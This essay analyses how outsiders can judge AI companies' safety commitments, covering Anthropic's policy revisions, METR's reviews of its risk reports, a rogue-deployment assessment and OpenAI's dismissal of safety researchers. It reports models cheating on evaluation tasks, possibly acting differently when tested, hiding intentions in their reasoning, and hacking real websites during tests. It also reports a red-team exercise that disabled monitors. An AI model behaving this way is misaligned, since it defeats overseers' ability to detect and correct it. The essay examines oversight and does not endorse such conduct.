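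The pressure matters more because the tests don't give clear answers, so the consequences of judging the risk high or low can easily decide the judgment. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic said that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. The tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

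In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that it needed them. That counts in its favour, but by its own account the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would have done if caution had meant stopping for a year.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic was probably under mild pressure to reach this conclusion, since crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written argument about misalignment, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The next research threshold would have required much stronger security, so a denial that a model had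 crossed it would have deserved more suspicion.

Outsiders can apply this reasoning to any company that decides for itself whether its models have reached a threshold. The more a company would lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, the weaker its denial is as evidence. When a company does admit the danger, outsiders can usually believe it. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the "Critical" level looks like one of the strictest in any policy, but it also gives OpenAI a strong reason to find that no model is Critical.

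Anthropic's solution was to reduce the consequences of admitting a model's risks. Karnofsky expects it to be easier to write honestly about those risks when an unfavorable finding no longer shuts the company down. A commenter objected that Anthropic had relieved the pressure by removing the consequences, and that the conflict between commercial success and safety would keep growing regardless. Both points seem right. Readers may now get a franker account of the danger, but the company is no longer bound to do much about it. Some of the pressure remains, because a finding that a model is "highly capable" can still trigger a delay or an external review.

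The other way to deal with the pressure is to keep the consequences and let someone else decide. Anthropic recommends something like this for the industry. It wrote in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### Change logs, redlines and reasons

A revision can weaken a rule and still be justified, so an outsider has to assess separately what changed and whether the reason was good.

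The easiest way to see what changed is a redline, which marks every addition and deletion in the new text. Anthropic links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but lists none for 3.0, the largest change. Because 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a redline would have been mostly crossed-out text, and a table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been more useful.

Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 to record "any differences from the prior draft" in its change log. The entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote candidly about what hadn't worked, but it never said plainly that it had dropped its commitment to pause, which Karnofsky called the biggest change in the new policy. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the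 list of risks and dropped a commitment to keep assessing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic gave no reason for these changes in the policy.

Longer entries can also leave out important changes. In the log entry for the October 2024 version, Anthropic listed eleven notable changes and said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It didn't mention that it had widened the exception for competitors in that version. This fits the pattern Zhu found across companies.

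Readers sometimes can't tell from a log entry whether a rule became stricter. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it had revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.0 had covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could help cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but only if they could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new threshold requires less damage but apparently more ability, and a reader would need to know a lot about weapons development to say which change matters more.

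The threshold for automated AI research is even harder to follow. In version 3.0, a model would reach it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and said on its website that the update didn't significantly change the substance of the policy. In the policy's change log, it also called the update mostly a clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

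In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. It said that using AI tools to keep AI progress at its usual speed wouldn't count, even if progress would have fallen to half that speed without them. Anthropic wanted to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. A model could also reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

This may well be the right definition. But even with a redline showing every change, an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic was writing down what it had always meant or changing the threshold because its models were getting close to it. Only records of the internal discussions could settle that.

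Anthropic relaxed a security standard in May 2025, at about the time when it would have had to meet that standard. In the same month that it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published a redline and explained that in the weapons scenarios that worried it, large numbers of people would get hold of an unguarded model, more likely by getting past its safeguards than through theft by an employee. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping technically sophisticated staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Publishing the change and the reason for it didn't make the standard any stronger, but it let readers see what had changed and dispute the reasoning.

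Outsiders can also check whether the stated reason supports the change. To show how hard the higher safety levels would be to meet, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called SL5, the report's highest security level, "currently not possible". But the standard Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was roughly SL4, one level lower, and the quotation doesn't show that SL4 is unachievable.

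Habryka's views offer better support for the change. He had argued for years that no AI company could protect its weights from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change its requirement before having to meet it. Since even a hostile critic thought the rule was unworkable, Anthropic probably had good reason to revise it. It also had good reason not to make the promise in the first place, and Habryka says he told its employees so at the time.

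Anyone can see whether Anthropic has broken the new rule by publishing a risk report late, but it is harder to tell whether the company has met the goals in its roadmap. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals, but outsiders had no way to check. The company said it had launched its ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

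Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser rule is a worse one. That is reasonable for people who can see the merits, but outsiders often can't, and they know from Zhu's comparison that companies have usually changed their commitments by weakening or dropping them. They can fairly expect a company that revises its policy to list what the old version forbade and the new one allows. For version 3.0, that list should have included Anthropic's new freedom, in most circumstances, to train a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress before it can protect that model from state-backed thieves.

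## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anyone can read Anthropic's risk reports and look for flaws in the argument, but the public versions leave out some of the evidence and summarise most of the rest. Three times between August 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic showed METR more than it showed the public, and METR published an assessment of the company's argument.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for estimating how long a task AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It had run these tests on Anthropic's models separately from the reviews, so it could compare the company's claims with its own results. In the reviews, METR responded to a case that Anthropic had written, whereas in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) it assessed four companies itself.

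### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, came out in February and covers four dangers. One is that AI models could automate research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. Progress might then be fast enough to upset the balance of power, or people might lose control of the models doing the research. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as very low.

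Anthropic argued that the risk was low for now because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not at or very close to the point of fully automating research in any key field, and its other models were weaker. It had mainly looked at AI research, which it treated as an early indicator for the other fields.

Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave this conclusion much support. Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on one set of research tasks. On another, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

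Anthropic asked members of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work on long tasks). It reported that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

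### The missing answer

Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that, in the first round of answers, three of the 16 had said the replacement was likely and two had said it was already possible. It followed up with these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) reports that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

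| | Likely or already possible | Less than a 50% chance | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 | 16 | 0 |

One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result. It matters more that nearly a third of the sample first gave an answer that implied higher risk, and that Anthropic followed up only with those people. If some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, Anthropic would not have found out. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

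METR had made the same mistake two months earlier. Anthropic had also used the survey in another report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) stated that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. By then METR had read an unredacted version of that report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It discovered the missing answer only after it got details of the follow-up, so access to an unredacted report was not enough without a request for the records behind a particular sentence.

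### Other problems with the argument

The survey would have been weak evidence even if all 16 people had clearly said no. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

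Anthropic could fairly reply that replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating all research, so the chance of full automation must be well below 50%. But this doesn't answer METR's other main objection, that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For instance, people might still choose the direction while models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic itself is concerned about models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" research. The February report's only direct evidence about acceleration was an early-stage estimate, in which Anthropic had low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady.

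METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early indicator. It thought Anthropic was probably right to do so, but the company had not compared AI research with other dangerous fields.

Some of the survey's wording may have nudged people towards saying no. Anthropic told them at the top of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue. It was more worried that people are bad at judging how much AI affects their work, as it had found in its own trials with software developers. People who had not used a model for long would find it especially hard to guess the most it could do.

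### Why METR still agreed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. But by the time it finished the review on 27 April, its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the mistakes it made. METR found this helpful, but not enough without the outside evidence.

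METR can consistently reject an argument and accept its conclusion, but this makes its ratings easy to misread. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is serious enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion, and it found no critical issues. But it wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not been reassuring. The label therefore depends partly on what METR knows from other sources. A reader who skims the table of ratings will see "Agree" next to the main claim and may not realise that METR thought Anthropic had failed to support it.

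The outside evidence is also seriously limited because it comes from months of uneventful public use. It can't help a company decide whether to release a model or let its own staff use it, and it will never exist for a model that Anthropic doesn't release. The review was also out of date in one respect when it appeared, because it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then.

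### What a public reader could have found

METR's original review raised five significant issues. A careful reader could have found most of them without any special access.

| Finding | What a reader would have needed |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people answered the survey | The risk report |
| A "no" could mean any chance up to 50% | The risk report |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | The risk report |
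| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as an early indicator | The risk report |
| Five people had first answered differently | The system card |
| One of the five never directly changed their answer | Private correspondence |
| The survey's wording could have influenced the answers | The private list of questions |
| The question allowed only for "modest" improvements in scaffolding | The private list of questions |

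Anyone could also have noticed that Opus 4.6 had passed the 0.6 mark on Anthropic's own research tasks. Of the five significant issues, only the missing answer clearly depended on private material. METR's doubts about how well people judge AI's effect on their work came from research it had already published.

Private access did let METR rule out some worse possibilities that the public can't rule out by reading closely, such as that Anthropic's summaries misrepresented what its staff had said, or that Anthropic left out signs of acceleration found in its monitoring. METR found the summaries generally consistent with what it had seen, apart from the missing answer and the word "modest".

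### The two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's other two reviews dealt with sabotage, the danger that a model might act on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe, for example by quietly undermining safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. The March 2026 review covered Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times.

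In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report, a draft review by an internal team whose job was to find faults in the report, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not trained the model in ways that might make its written reasoning misleadingly innocent. This matters because Anthropic relies on that reasoning to notice when a model is planning something bad. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out.

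Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report. This correction is the best result in any of the three reviews. The public could not have found the error, and apparently the people at Anthropic who wrote the first answer didn't know about it either.

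To check whether the company's other answers were honest, METR tried to interview employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models. The process worked well for finding honest mistakes, but it would have been much less reliable against a company that wanted to mislead.

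METR thought the redactions in both reports were reasonable. In 2025 Anthropic had removed technical details about training, the differences between models and its internal research, and METR persuaded it to tell readers more about some of what was missing. In 2026 Anthropic made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought some information from one of these passages could have been published with little harm, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own operations. It said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions.

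The main disagreement in both reviews was about whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a model with bad intentions. A model might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual. In 2025 METR added that a model might learn to do this without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. By March METR had some examples of bad behaviour. Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic's assessment had missed some of this behaviour, it might have missed other things too. METR also complained that Anthropic had too little evidence of what the model could not do, and that much of it came from the same staff survey.

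METR dropped or downgraded several objections after private explanations from Anthropic. For example, readers learn that Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 had become less likely to refuse work on AI safety research, but not what the explanation was. Anthropic also told METR privately that a test of the model's ability to carry out a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR a little less worried about that ability but a little more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

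Anthropic also revised its reports in response to criticism. During the 2025 review, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. These changes improved the report, but readers saw an argument that METR had already helped to correct. In 2026 METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and recommended that people read the first. This is better because the reviews are partly meant to find out how well Anthropic assesses risk when nobody is correcting it.

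Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR changed only one minor point, in March, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared. In future, METR wants to limit the company's control to redacting sensitive information.

### When Anthropic has to get a review

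METR's work on the February risk report was voluntary. In the current version of its policy, 3.4, Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular external reviews. It must get one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body intended to hold Anthropic to its mission, asks for it. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only if a risk report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it is past the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions would prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether its conclusions were right.

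Anthropic decides whether a model has met the first condition. When it revised the threshold for automated research in April and July, it also changed when it must call in a reviewer. The second condition is met if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust judges the redactions significant. Employees who see the unredacted report can also object, though since July Anthropic has had to show it to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

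The second condition doesn't cover mistakes unrelated to redactions, which readers may miss even though they can assess a complete report themselves. METR's most useful private discovery in May was that a plain sentence concealed a missing answer, in a section where Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions. If Anthropic published a full report on a much more dangerous model, with a similar mistake in a summary, its policy wouldn't require an outside review unless the Trust asked for one.

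| Version | Date in 2026 | Change relevant to external review |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduced risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Revised the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request reviews and approve the choice of reviewer |
| 3.3 | 26 May | None listed |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the threshold again and let several reviewers split a report between them |

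Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, but needs the Trust's approval. The reviewer must have experience with dangerous capabilities and good reasons to be candid, so its success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it. It may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. These are good rules, but few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to meet them.

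The timing of the reviews is less good. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewer gets it within a week of that. Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. A critical review would normally come too late to affect the first decision, though it could embarrass the company or change the next one. METR's review of the February report took 52 days from the first private material to the final draft. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

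Reviewers under these rules can publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except confidential information. That appears to rule out the kind of veto METR accepted.

### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The Trust had been able to request a review of all or part of the report since April, but did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least request one next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put external review first among the things that could settle the questions the report raised.

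The case for a review was strong. The report is 186 pages long and covers two models that Anthropic had not released. One of them, Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic intends to use it only internally. METR had relied on evidence from months of public use to accept the February conclusion, and nobody outside Anthropic will have such evidence for Model 2. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

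Some of the evidence had improved since February. Anthropic now had a test that measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems its staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic said a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can track this score across reports, but only Anthropic can check the problems or explain why the threshold should be 85%.

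Anthropic had also expanded its monitoring. In March METR had recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all coding sessions, up from 10%. By August one monitor covered all of the model's reasoning and answers from the most common agent tools, for most internal users. A second, broader monitor still sampled only a quarter of the actions considered potentially important. A METR employee tested the system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This help was useful, but it wasn't a review of Anthropic's overall argument.

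The cybersecurity incidents show a limit that even a full review would have had. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during tests and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) says the first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. METR finished its review of the February report in April as well. METR could ask for evidence Anthropic had overlooked or described badly, but it would have needed to search the raw records itself to find an incident the company didn't know about. Anthropic has since agreed to work with METR on an independent review of these incidents.

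### The annual compliance review

METR's reviews assessed whether the risk was low. They didn't establish whether Anthropic had followed its own policy. METR came closest to doing so in 2025, when it asked about whistleblowing and Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage.

Under the policy, Anthropic is to commission a separate outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer would not have to decide how dangerous a model is or whether a safety argument is convincing. Such a review could have found the late tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2024, which outsiders had no way to notice.

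No result of such a review appears to be public. As of 26 May 2026, Anthropic had not mentioned one on its page of policy updates. The promise was already in version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, so a review should have been due by about mid-2026, unless Anthropic reset the deadline when it rewrote the policy.

That doesn't prove Anthropic broke its promise. It committed to commissioning a review, not to publishing it, so one may have taken place in private. Outsiders had the same problem with the audits OpenAI promised in 2023. Anthropic could easily clear this up by saying who did any review and when, even if it kept the findings confidential.

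## The terms on which companies let outsiders in

METR saw the evidence behind Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic chose to show it, and for the first two reviews of 2026 Anthropic kept the right to stop METR from publishing. Readers need to know these terms to judge how much weight to give a favourable review. METR got better terms for its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and it was unusually frank about how far those terms still favoured the companies.

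### What the companies gave METR

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company's internal use of AI during that month, so it didn't have to wait for a release and could study models that the public had never seen. The summary that METR published and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describe what it received:

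- access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works)
- non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used AI agents, how the company monitored them, and how fast progress was going
- some technical information about how the models were built, and statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible
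- private reports of incidents in which agents had misbehaved

METR could test the models itself, but for much of the rest it had to rely on what the companies told it. The main exception was monitoring at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes. An Anthropic employee had started the project separately from the assessment, and METR said it hoped for similar projects at other companies. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. METR published the results in October.

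METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report, which came out in May. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments, but none of them could block the report. The year before, OpenAI could have blocked publication of METR's review of its gpt-oss tests.

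METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The companies could not veto the report, so readers have less reason to worry that the companies suppressed a more alarming conclusion.

### Leaving without a trace

Any company could leave the assessment, for any reason, until it had approved the use of some of its non-public information. METR would not disclose that the company had left. Since the private reports came before the approvals, a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then decide whether to stay.

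Suppose Northfield, the imaginary company with the biology exam, joins a similar assessment with four competitors. The evaluator stages attacks on each company's monitoring system. The competitors' systems catch 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% of the attacks, but Northfield's catches 30%. After reading its private report, Northfield withdraws from the assessment.

| | Average caught | Caught by the worst system |
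|---|---|---|
| All five companies | 70% | 30% |
| The four in the public report | 80% | 70% |

Every number in the public report is correct, but the report makes the industry look safer than it is. The average has risen by 10 points and the worst result by 40. The worst result matters more here, because one company with poor monitoring is enough for a rogue deployment.

If the evaluator could add that five companies had started and four had finished, readers would know that the average for all five was between 64% and 84%, and that the worst system might have scored well below 70%. The withdrawal wouldn't show that the fifth company had a bad result, since its lawyers might have objected to the terms.

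There is no evidence that a fifth company dropped out of METR's assessment. The trouble is that there wouldn't be any.

METR offered the silent exit partly to build good relations with the companies, and it may well have been a sensible concession for a first attempt. A company that fears being trapped in an embarrassing process can refuse to start, and then outsiders learn nothing about it. The option should become less useful to these four companies, because METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026 and readers would notice if Meta, say, were missing from the next report. But a company joining for the first time could still leave without the public knowing.

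### What METR left out

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It said the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not marked these removals in the text.

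METR said that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In its progress report, for example, METR describes the monitoring systems as "of variable quality" without saying whose were worse.

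Any careful writer drops claims they can't defend, but readers can't tell whether METR was as strict with flattering claims as with unflattering ones. METR stands by its conclusions. Its admissions, like Karnofsky's about pressure at Anthropic, are credible because they are unflattering.

The pressure comes mainly from the need for access, not money. A reader commented under METR's summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant amount of free computing credit on the companies' models, but it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could presumably pay for some of that computing. However, it can get access to an unreleased model only from the company that made it.

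### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on individual employees to answer their questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and one of the disputed reasons was contact with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had published a detailed report in late August.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. According to a letter from the three researchers, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had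 fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

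The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR under a policy that limited what he could share, and he could have broken that policy with good intentions. OpenAI could also have applied a vague policy more strictly to people who had become inconvenient. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to choose between these explanations.

OpenAI kept working with METR. The results of the monitoring project came out two weeks after the dismissals became public, and METR was one of the organisations in the pilot that OpenAI began in November. This suggests OpenAI did not want to shut evaluators out, though a company can welcome evaluators and still want tight control over what its staff tell them.

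The researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had discouraged people at OpenAI from disagreeing openly about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, an employee who reads about the case may decide to answer an evaluator's questions as narrowly as possible. The evaluator could then miss something important, because evaluators often don't know what to ask. METR found the error about training pressure in Anthropic's 2025 report only because it asked for more detail and Anthropic looked again. A company could reassure its staff by writing down what they may tell an evaluator and whom to ask when they aren't sure.

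### More access and more redactions

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see much more than the public and have them report their evidence and conclusions. The aim was for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and set out some conditions for an evaluator's independence, such as holding no equity in the company.

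The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic could not veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

A week after the announcement, the law and policy site Just Security published *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, in which the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR's work that autumn offers some evidence, because METR reviewed different parts of Anthropic's August risk report on different terms.

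| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could do | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company assessment, May 2026 | Internal models and other non-public information | Leave silently, or withhold its own non-public information | METR noted only those it thought highly relevant |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | None |
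| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence, with METR free to say so |

METR had agreed to do the October review before Anthropic announced the new access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight and say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

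In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

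Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed but a great deal from the one based on deeper access. An evaluator who has seen how a company does its research has many more secrets to give away than one who has read only a risk report, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been. Better measures are what the evaluator saw and whether it could describe the gaps. The November review was better on both counts than the four-company assessment.

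Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a good reason, and the problem is hard to avoid here because the best evidence that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic may also show a competitor how to do the same. But the public has to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret. Much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to weigh it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Other experts would want to see the evidence behind this disagreement.

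Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, for instance, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. Cotra thought the field could not develop safety standards if it had to rely on opaque judgement. Unlike a bank's auditor, METR has no established rules to apply, so its conclusions are less useful to people who can't see how it reached them.

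### The inquiry into Anthropic's agents

METR's inquiry, announced in September, concerns incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites during tests. Unlike a review of a risk report, it is meant to determine why particular agents acted as they did and whether the company's fixes will stop others from doing the same.

METR had already set out in July what such an investigation should involve. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and judge whether the planned countermeasures dealt with the cause. As The Decoder reported, METR thought investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need to interview staff and to have either complete transcripts or the environments in which the incidents took place. A full investigation could take weeks or months,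 though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

This is a useful standard for judging the inquiry. Showing METR what Anthropic's risk assessment team sees may not be enough, because Anthropic itself was slow to notice the first incident. METR would need to be able to search the raw records and decide for itself what counts as an incident. Its freedom to publish its account of the causes also matters, because Anthropic has previously redacted details of how it trains its models.

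METR's list of updates included no report from the inquiry as of 5 November. There may still be one, because the list also omits METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Do companies change anything?

Access does little good if companies ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard, looks for signs that companies responded to evaluators' findings. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

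Most of these were not warnings about a particular company. The researchers narrowed them to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and stated which finding it was responding to.

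They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

The study gives a minimum of 14% for how often companies act on serious problems, and the true figure could be much higher. The study counts a company as not responding even if it fixed the problem the next day without mentioning the evaluator. A company might keep quiet because it didn't want to admit to a hazard, or because describing the fix would help people get around it. For models that are still publicly available, researchers could narrow the range of possible figures by repeating the original tests to see whether the problems remain.

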